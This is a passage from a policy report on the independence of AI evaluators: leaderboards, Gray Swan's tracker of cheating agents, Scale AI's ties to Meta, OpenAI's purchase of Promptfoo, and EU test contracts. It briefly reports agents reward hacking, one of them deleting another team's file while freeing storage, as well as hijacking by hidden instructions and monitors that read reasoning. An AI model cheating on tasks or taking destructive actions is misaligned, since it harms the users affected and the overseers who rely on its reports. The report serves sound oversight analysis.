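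- They should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The third condition is mostly about disclosure, though it would also take away much of the developer's control over the text. The other conditions would reduce dependence if companies followed them, but OpenAI's pilots already differ from them in important respects. Transluce doesn't have employee-like access, and it is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a much broader restriction than a temporary redaction. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers may also conflict with the rule against other significant business, depending on what OpenAI pays for.

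Embedding auditors in a company could create another kind of dependence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go for Friday drinks with the company's staff, who become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the auditors who work inside the company and having colleagues outside it write the conclusions would keep most of the benefit of that access and limit the friendships.

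Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to enforce, because a developer can punish an evaluator simply by not inviting it back and saying that it needed different expertise this time. A longer contract would help. If OpenAI had to commit, before seeing the first report, to giving an evaluator agreed access to its next three models, it could not use access to the second model to influence what the evaluator wrote about the first. The problem would return with the third model, when the contract ran out, unless the evaluator also had a legal right of access.

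## Leaderboards and dashboards run by companies that sell to AI developers

Leaderboards, which rank models from many developers, mostly avoid the problem of access because they cover models already on the market. A company that runs one should therefore find it easier to publish bad news than METR or Apollo Research would. But some of these companies, including Arena and Gray Swan, also sell tests to the developers they rank. Arena has the public vote on chatbots' answers, and Gray Swan began in December 2026 to publish how often AI agents cheat.

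### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor to its website types in a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each contestant's strength from the results of many pairings. For two models, ignoring ties, the arithmetic is:

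score gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins ÷ losses)

Suppose model A beats model B in 640 of 1,000 votes. A has 1.78 wins for every loss, which puts it 100 points above B. If B beats model C in 600 of 1,000 votes, B is 70 points above C. Arena can then place A 170 points above C, even if the two have never been compared directly, and predict that A would win about 73% of the time. With hundreds of models, no set of scores matches every result exactly, so a program finds the set that best fits all the votes.

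### Publishing the best of ten equal models

A developer that can test several versions of a model in private, and publish only one score, can gain points from luck alone. Suppose it enters ten variants that are equally good, each with a true score of 1,200. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the typical error in a score is about 11 points. The highest of ten random results lies, on average, 1.54 typical errors above the true value:

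expected best score = 1,200 + 1.54 × 11 ≈ 1,217

The developer publishes the variant that scored 1,217 and withdraws the other nine, gaining 17 points without improving anything. Voters would barely notice even a true lead of 17 points, which means winning only 52% of votes, but the extra points can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the developer Cohere, to the Arena leaderboard. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose which score to publish can exploit the noise by publishing the higher one.

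They also entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Here voters may really have preferred the higher-scoring variant. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is a reasonable defence of private testing as long as the developer releases the winning variant.

In 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on Arena's leaderboard, but the version Meta released to the public gave shorter and plainer answers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the leaderboard's comparisons between models so people could see the difference, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they would get.

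### Who got private tests and voting data

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this, and the group also included researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities.

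"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. It found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that Arena had told only some developers that they could test variants privately. Arena denies favouritism. It says its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Even if all of that is right, the policy favours companies that can afford to build dozens of variants.

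Developers also get data from the votes, because they can collect the questions that people ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the votes, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

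Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The study gives fully open-source models 8.9%, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting may well correct the scores, but developers whose models are shown less often still get less data.

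To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same number of examples but varied the share from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model learned to please Arena's voters more than it improved in general.

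Arena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by an AI model, so the experiment provides no evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But two tests can rank ordinary models alike and still give different results for a model trained specifically for one of them. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with Arena-style questions, but the gain on the real leaderboard could be much smaller than 112%.

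The two sides also disagree about how much private testing inflates a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena notes that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. The method in the example above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality.

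### The rules Arena changed

Arena's current rules, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), address several of these complaints. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that it quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. A developer that wants a score just before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model.

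Arena also marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This is stricter than its first promise, which applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new votes also correct well for luck. If Arena adds 2,000 of them to the 1,000 in the example, the undeserved 17-point advantage shrinks to about six points. If Arena dropped the old votes, the advantage would disappear.

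But Arena did not accept the study's main recommendation, to publish every score, including those of private variants. It also did not set a fixed limit on how many variants a developer can test at once, though Singh and colleagues had suggested three. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena still gives developers the results and conversations privately. The public therefore sees the best variant's score without learning how many others the developer tested. Employers in New York could similarly pay for bias audits and then decide whether to post them.

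Collecting new votes after a model's release also can't correct for tuning the model to voters' tastes. If voters like long, enthusiastic answers, they will still like them after the release. This matters more to a regulator, who may want to know whether the answers are true or safe, than to somebody choosing a chatbot.

### From research project to a company with AI developers as customers

Grants and donations paid for Arena at first, according to Bridge Middle East. In May 2025, soon after the dispute over the study, the founders raised $100 million from investors. They raised another $150 million in a round announced in January 2026. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* lists the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm as the lead investors, with Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed among the others. Roof and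 Drew report that the second round valued the company at $1.7 billion and that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

These customers buy AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025. It tests a developer's models with Arena's voters and supplies samples of their feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By January 2026, sales were running at more than $30 million a year. Sacra's *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises*, an analysis for investors, puts the rate at $100 million by late June and infers that most of it came from a few large contracts. If ten customers paid equal shares of that $100 million, losing one would cost Arena $10 million a year.

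Arena therefore has a conflict of interest, though it has less control over its results than a credit rating agency, whose analysts can talk themselves into giving a client a better rating. Arena's scores come from votes by people who don't know which model they are judging. Arena could still favour a customer through the rules, for example by changing which votes it filters out or which rival models it retires. It has published its ranking software and some of the votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

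The data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* end five months before Arena's paid service began, so the paper cannot show whether paying customers do better, and payments for that service cannot explain the unequal treatment it describes. A better test would compare developers' scores before and after they became customers, relative to their results on other benchmarks over the same period. Researchers would need the contract dates and the full voting record. Arena at least names no AI developer among its lead investors, whereas developers have bought part or all of two other testing suppliers, Scale AI and Promptfoo.

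### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University and sells security for AI systems. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced a $40 million investment and listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of the company's platform. Gray Swan's products include Shade, which attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while the system runs. Eleven recent system cards cite the company's work.

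On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public dashboard with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was using.

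OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The order near the top is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these top models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both Gray Swan customers, took the first seven places. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to developers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) reports that this committee can halt the release of a model. Kolter thus helps run a company that earns money from OpenAI while leading the committee that decides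 whether OpenAI's models are safe enough. The same committee will receive Transluce's full report on OpenAI.

None of this proves that the ranking is biased, and some results are evidence against bias. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another benchmark, which tests whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. Nvidia is developing 12 further benchmarks with Gray Swan, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly on this test, with a 94.3% chance of being hijacked within 15 attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have ranked best on cheating because they worked harder to prevent it.

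Customers could have an advantage even if Gray Swan scores everyone honestly. A developer that buys private tests learns which faults Gray Swan looks for and can fix them before the public test, much as a company can hire ISS's subsidiary to help with a pay plan that ISS will judge. The developer's model might then cheat less in general, or only in the kinds of scenario that Gray Swan uses.

Outsiders would struggle to tell which. Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to reuse but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Arena's example shows why this precaution is sensible, but it means nobody else can rerun the test. A public institute could inspect the questions in confidence and repeat a sample of the runs, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

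### Public bodies and private rankings

In March and April 2025, the UK's AISI and Gray Swan ran a contest in which members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI models misbehave (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Google DeepMind and Anthropic as sponsors. A public body's test therefore depended partly on money from developers that Gray Swan also ranks, though the organisers kept the models anonymous during the contest, which made it harder for participants to favour a particular developer.

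Running a contest together is different from relying on a private ranking for an official decision. UK AISI also measures cheating itself, using an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions and flags anything that broke the rules of the task. Where its tests cover the same models as Gray Swan's, officials can compare the results.

A regulator without such a source would be in a weaker position. If a government department bought only agents that cheat in fewer than 5% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, it would give Gray Swan a regulatory licence, and every developer near the threshold would have a new reason to buy Gray Swan's private tests. The department would do better to describe the test it wants and accept results from any competent evaluator.

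### Tracing a score to its source

Dashboards often combine several tests into one number, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does with its index of models. The ranking then depends on the weight given to each test. Suppose one model scores 90 on mathematics and 50 on following instructions, while another scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, the second model wins by 71 to 70. If mathematics counts for 60%, the first wins by 74 to about 71. An operator could therefore favour a customer through its choice of weights, without altering any test results. Readers need to see both the separate scores and the weights to notice this.

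*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an open tool that collects published results from many sources, matches different names for the same model, and links each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to Artificial Analysis's figure for accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 test. It also shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and which details are missing.

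By June 2026 the tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt's wording. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. Different test settings might explain many of these differences, but readers can't tell without the missing details.

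The tool can show a regulator how little evidence supports a score, but it cannot check whether the score is right because it doesn't run any tests. It also relies partly on an AI model to compile its descriptions of benchmarks, which could introduce errors. It records whether the developer, a third party or both together did the testing, but a regulator would need more information to discover that a third party also sells services to the developer.

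Evaluation Cards also cannot recover results that nobody published. If a developer privately tests 27 variants and announces one score, the tool can record only that score. Registering each test in advance would reveal that results were missing, as it would with New York's unpublished audits. Reuel and colleagues include advance registration in their framework but leave it to separate systems, which a developer would have to join before it knew how well its models would do.

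## Scale AI and Promptfoo: testing suppliers bought by AI developers

AI developers can own a testing supplier as well as buy from it. Scale AI was designing tests with the US government when Meta, a developer of frontier models, bought 49% of it in June 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose testing software some of OpenAI's rivals used.

### Scale's agreement with the US government

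Scale mainly sells training data. It hires people, some with doctorates, to write and label the examples that models learn from, and its research arm also designs tests. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had direct testing agreements with the institute, and Scale was to make testing available to developers of every size.

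Scale AI announced that the two would write the tests together, on subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could have Scale test its model once and then choose to share the results with a network of national institutes. The government would use the data it received to inform standards and policy. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive and would probably not keep up with demand.

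Developers did not have to take part, so the agreement gave Scale no regulatory licence. It also let developers withhold bad results.

The agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal agency can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the company. Scale therefore had to earn its return elsewhere, and most of its revenue came from AI developers. Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, about $150 million of it from Google. Scale had a conflict of interest even before the Meta deal, since a harsh assessment of Google's models could have annoyed a customer that provided about a sixth of its revenue.

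### Meta's stake and the customers who left

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025) reported that the shares carry no voting rights. But Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on what it calls superintelligence, and he kept a seat on Scale's board.

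Other developers reacted within days. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, but Reuters' sources said it now intended to leave. Microsoft was also reducing its work with Scale, and xAI wanted to end its own. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on, and they feared that Meta would learn their research plans. OpenAI's finance chief said at first that the company would keep using Scale, because "acquisitions are going to happen". Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale.

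Scale would have lost some of this business without the deal. OpenAI told Metz that it had already started winding down its work with Scale because it needed more specialised data, and Google had been looking for additional suppliers for over a year. Still, according to Reuters, the deal led Google to try to move all its key contracts, which it could do quickly because of how the industry writes them.

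The customers' fear matters for oversight because developers must also trust whoever evaluates their unreleased models. A developer that won't let Scale label its data has little reason to let it test one of those models. Scale could therefore lose access to them even if it never told Meta anything.

Scale tried to reassure its customers. Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information, and that Wang would have no role in daily operations. They also said Scale's rules included recusal for conflicts of interest. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), interim chief executive Jason Droege said of Meta that "there’s no preferential access that they have to anything".

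These promises mostly cover secrecy, which the customers had asked about. A regulator also has to worry about leniency, because Scale could protect every rival's secrets and still be lenient in testing the models of a company that owns nearly half of it.

### What CAISI did after the sale

CAISI continued to work with Scale, and in October 2026 the two produced their first benchmark, DualChem (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). (The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either legitimate researchers or someone planning harm. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, writes in *Introducing DualChem* (2026) that government experts also helped define the scope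 and question categories.

Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could be misused and answered it anyway. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32% to about 48% with a model's help.

So models have been tested under the agreement, but on Scale's initiative. Neither Sehwag nor FedScoop mentions a developer that used the voluntary service promised in 2025. The results reflect poorly on the industry, which is some evidence that Scale isn't lenient in general. They don't show whether Scale treats Meta like other developers, and its DualChem announcement described no special arrangement for judging Meta's models. CAISI could easily check this by running the 600 questions on Meta's models itself.

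Leaked questions would be a subtler problem. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot have seen it. But Scale also sells training data and has said it will do more of that work for Meta. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of 600 risky questions. Its developer then obtains 120 of them and trains the model to refuse those. The model now answers 384 questions, or 64%, and looks much safer than it is. Nobody has alleged a leak, but CAISI would do better to inspect the separation between Scale's testing and data businesses than to rely on the company's assurances.

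CAISI has not become dependent on Scale. According to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models itself, including ones from DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, NIST says. That July, NIST launched its own evaluation platform, with test data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

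Meta was not among the three companies that signed in May. A month later, the government was asking Meta to share its models for review, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). CAISI had the most to gain from direct access to Meta's models because Scale is the wrong firm to examine them.

### Scale's other government work

Scale's business with governments grew after the sale. The Pentagon gave it a $500 million contract for sifting data and supporting decisions, five times the size of one from September 2025 (Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026)). Defence officials had less reason than Google to leave Scale, because the Pentagon doesn't compete with Meta. A government body that helps to oversee Meta would have a different problem if it hired Scale, because it would rely on a supplier tied to the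 company it oversees.

In October 2025 Scale signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. It covers joint tests, shared data, work on international standards and policy collaboration "to inform the implementation of the AI Basic Act", Korea's main AI law (Scale AI, 2025). A company partly owned by Meta may therefore advise Korea on how to apply a law that affects AI developers. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, calling this regulatory capture would require proof that the advice moved the law towards Meta's interest, but Korean officials could at least publish the advice. Scale has since made a similar agreement with Singapore. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the first product of that agreement, which tested 19 models on 1,860 scenarios in Singapore law.

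In May, Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposed making third-party evaluators "the backbone" of American government testing. Agencies would name the risks that worry them, evaluators would build and run the tests, and agencies would interpret the results. Developers would provide early access under formal agreements.

The proposal responds to a real problem, the US government's heavy dependence on developers to assess and disclose the dangers of their own models, and it leaves policy decisions with the government. But it sets no limit on who may own an evaluator, although a developer owned 49% of Scale when Scale published the proposal. Scale also says the plan needs no new legislation. Without it, developers could still refuse access.

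An agency might also find it hard to stop relying on Scale's tests. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could build tests "over and over again" in any field to give the government a complete testing capacity. An agency that accepted would build up years of scores that only Scale's methods could extend. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, Mohamed's post on Scale's own blog, says that a public agency can easily replace a model, but that its decision about how much of a system to build or buy sets its course for years.

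Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, is a former Scale executive who spent four years at the company, according to Fortune (2025). CAISI coordinates with that office on evaluations (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). There is no sign that Kratsios steered work to Scale, but his past job is a good reason for CAISI to publish how it picks its partners.

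### Promptfoo: an open tool with a new owner

Promptfoo began as a spare-time project by Ian Webster, an engineer at the chat service Discord. It automatically attacks an AI application by sending messages as a malicious user might, records the ones that make the application leak data or break its rules, and uses them to devise better attacks. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that more than 248 people have contributed code and that, according to Promptfoo's website, teams at Anthropic and Google use it.

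OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company then had 23 staff and about 130,000 active users a month. They promised to keep the program open source and keep supporting other developers' models. OpenAI (2026) also promised to keep it open source, and said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work.

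No government had chosen Promptfoo as an evaluator, so no regulator directly lost one when OpenAI bought it. But OpenAI is marketing the combination partly as a way for customers to document their tests and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". If a regulator asks a bank for evidence about its AI agent, the bank may send a report from OpenAI's testing tool about an agent built on OpenAI's model.

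The sale may well improve the program, since OpenAI can afford more engineers than a start-up that had raised about $23 million. The investors would have wanted to sell their shares eventually. A regulator should expect any supplier funded by venture capital to be sold, often to one of the companies that most need its product.

### What the open licence protects

Promptfoo's code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. OpenAI cannot withdraw that permission for versions already published. If OpenAI neglected the program or closed later versions, others could fork the last open version, developing it separately under a new name.

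A fork costs money, though. If it needed five engineers at $250,000 a year each (invented figures), it would cost $1.25 million a year, or $125,000 for each of ten organisations sharing it. Users would tolerate some decline in the tool before paying that, so the licence limits how badly an owner can treat them but doesn't remove the owner's advantage.

The owner also decides which contributions to accept and what its own staff work on. OpenAI could write many tests for a weakness common in rivals' models and few for one common in its own. This could happen without bad intent, because engineers tend to fix the problems their colleagues and customers report. Since development is public, outsiders can look for such a pattern, for example by comparing how quickly the maintainers fix faults affecting Anthropic's models and those affecting OpenAI's, before and after the sale. Outsiders cannot make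 a similar check on Scale's questions, which are private.

A company that runs Promptfoo entirely on its own computers can keep its test results there. If it uses a hosted service, whoever operates the servers may learn which attacks worked and against whose model. The licence covers the code but gives customers no control over those records. OpenAI's rivals have the same reason for caution as Scale's customers had, but they can keep using the software without the hosted service.

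### Inspect: a public alternative

Inspect, the free program that the UK's AISI and several other national institutes use to run tests, also carries the MIT licence, but AISI's own engineers maintain it, with help from outside contributors. AISI sells no models and has no shares that a developer could buy.

Britain's main cost is the engineers' pay, which comes out of AISI's general budget. As an illustration, eight people at £120,000 each, including overheads, would cost £960,000 a year. A sum of that order is small for a government and would save every other user from writing the same software.

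Public ownership also carries a risk, because a minister could cut Inspect's budget and foreign users would have no vote on the decision. They could fork Inspect, as Promptfoo's users could fork Promptfoo. Inspect runs tests, but it can't replace everything Scale supplies, because someone still has to write 600 good chemistry questions and find experts to check them.

Some non-profits offer a middle option. CAISI has signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for computing on data that its owners keep private (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). A non-profit has no shares, so an AI developer could not buy a stake in it as Meta did when it bought 49% of Scale AI, but a large donor could still gain influence.

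### Contract terms for a change of owner

A regulator that relies on a private supplier can use the contract to prepare for the supplier's sale. NIST's template *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is the best public guide to what CAISI may have agreed with Scale, though the signed version may differ because the template allows exceptions in an appendix.

The first useful contract term is notice of a change of ownership. An older NIST agreement required the company to report within 30 days if it came under foreign control, or if anything else changed that was relevant to the project's appendix. An AI regulator needs a broader duty that applies when any assessed company buys, say, 5% of the supplier, gains a seat on its board or hires its chief executive. Meta's deal would have met all three conditions. The supplier should give notice when the parties sign, in confidence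 if necessary, so that the regulator can secure its data before the deal closes.

The 2018 model agreement already lets either side leave on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and lets NIST leave at once if control of the supplier passes to a foreign company or government. Meta's purchase would not have allowed an immediate exit, because Meta is American and its shares in Scale carry no votes. If Scale's agreement follows the model, CAISI could still have left by mid-July 2025 and chose to stay. But the supplier has the same 30-day right, so a new owner could end a project that was about to embarrass it. The model also lets a company transfer the agreement, without NIST's consent, to whoever takes over the relevant part of its business. A regulator should delete the transfer clause and require the supplier to finish any evaluation already under way.

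Public ownership of the tests would make it much easier to leave a supplier. NIST's model does not go that far, though it lets both sides use all the data from the project and gives the government a permanent licence to copy and adapt what the company creates alone. However, the company can treat data as confidential if it produced them by itself, at its own site and expense. NIST may then use them only for the agreed research and normally cannot pass them to another evaluator. If Scale wrote DualChem's questions on those terms, CAISI might have the questions but be unable to give them to Scale's replacement. The European Commission's AI Office has gone further and owns the tests it buys.

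A government that pays nothing for a test has a weak claim to own it outright, and a supplier would charge a paying government more if it could not sell the test again. A cheaper compromise is a licence that lets the regulator give the test to any evaluator it appoints, while the supplier keeps the commercial rights.

The last term is portable data. The 2018 model obliges both sides to exchange the project's data, but leaves them to agree later on what happens to research products that would be hard to replace, which will be difficult if they have just fallen out over a sale. A better clause would require the supplier to deliver the questions, marking instructions, code and full records of each run every quarter, in an open format. Before ending the contract, the regulator could then have another evaluator repeat an old test to check whether anything was missing, while the supplier still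 had to provide it.

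## The European Commission's contracts for AI tests and rule-drafting support

The AI Office pays for the tests it commissions, unlike CAISI in its agreement with Scale AI, so it can more easily insist on keeping them private. It has urgently needed them since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, order corrective action and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability.

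These powers are of little use if the office can't judge a model for itself. To check a developer's claim that its new model gives criminals no useful help with hacking, the office has to decide what kinds of help would matter, test for them, and defend the result against a company that knows the model far better. In 2025 the office asked outside suppliers for help with most of this work.

### The €9.08 million tender

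Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the budget at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Bidders had until 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety researchers to apply, gives the budgets of the first four lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, €1.8 million
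2. cyberattacks, €2 million
3. loss of human control over AI, €1.8 million
4. harmful manipulation of people, €1.2 million
5. sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that depend on how society uses a model
6. software for testing AI agents

That leaves €2.28 million for the last two.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes much the same work for each of the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm might happen. For the second lot, they might imagine a criminal with little training who uses a model to break into a hospital's network. They would identify the steps where he needs help, choose or write a test for each, and agree with the office on a score that should cause concern.

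The contractors also write a standard procedure and a report template to make results comparable across models, and they regularly brief the office on new models and risks. On request, they carry out more complex evaluations, including red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Uplift studies are slow and need many volunteers, so it makes sense to order one only when a simpler test gives a worrying result.

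Some tests will come from public collections, but the notice also calls for new ones "private to the Commission". If the office runs the private tests through a developer's service, it will need either the developer's promise to keep no record of the questions or a secure environment like the one AISI piloted with Anthropic.

The notice doesn't address who will own the tests, which is a separate question from whether they stay private. The Commission's standard service contract usually gives the EU ownership of whatever a supplier creates under it, but only a licence to use material the supplier already had. SecureBio (2026), a supplier on the CBRN lot, plans to use existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test. The office could therefore give a test created under the contract to another supplier in 2029, but it might need SecureBio's permission to adapt an existing one.

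The sixth lot carries the greatest risk of lock-in. It covers the software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents. If the other contractors build their tests to run only on that software, replacing it would mean rewriting the tests. The AI Office could avoid this by requiring every test to also run on Inspect, AISI's free program.

### Who won the contracts

A group led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk models, as its partners. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for expertise on the weapons, and Equistamp for building the tests. The work will last three years. If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million and the six organisations share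 it equally, each will receive €100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one specialist.

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks together with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their project began in January 2026 and ends in late 2028. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The lead winners of the remaining four lots are harder to identify from public announcements.

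Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act. That experience should be useful, though Technopolis may be slower than a newcomer to notice a risk that the Code overlooks.

The CBRN group has closer ties to the companies it will help assess. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reports outside tests by SecureBio and FAR.AI. Neither organisation mentions work for AI developers in its announcement of the EU contract, and FAR.AI describes itself as independent. Such work doesn't make them unsuitable, since experience with frontier models is much of what the AI Office is paying for. However, while OpenAI can't remove them from the Commission's project, it could stop inviting them to test its unreleased models.

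The AI Office could require each contractor to report any money, computing credits or early access it receives from developers. It could also bar an organisation from evaluating a model it had already tested for the developer, because finding a new danger would mean admitting it had missed one earlier.

Contractors may also have reasons to be too harsh. An organisation that raises money to reduce the dangers of AI has a reason to find dangers, and developers might use this to argue for excluding it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, considered a similar argument in *Decision on how the European Commission handled concerns regarding alleged conflicts*. An association of tobacco and nicotine manufacturers had objected that an anti-smoking network had a conflict of interest and should not work on a tobacco control contract. The Ombudsman was satisfied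 with how the Commission had assessed this. A commitment to preventing harm is different from a financial stake in the result, though it is still a good reason to have somebody else repeat the tests.

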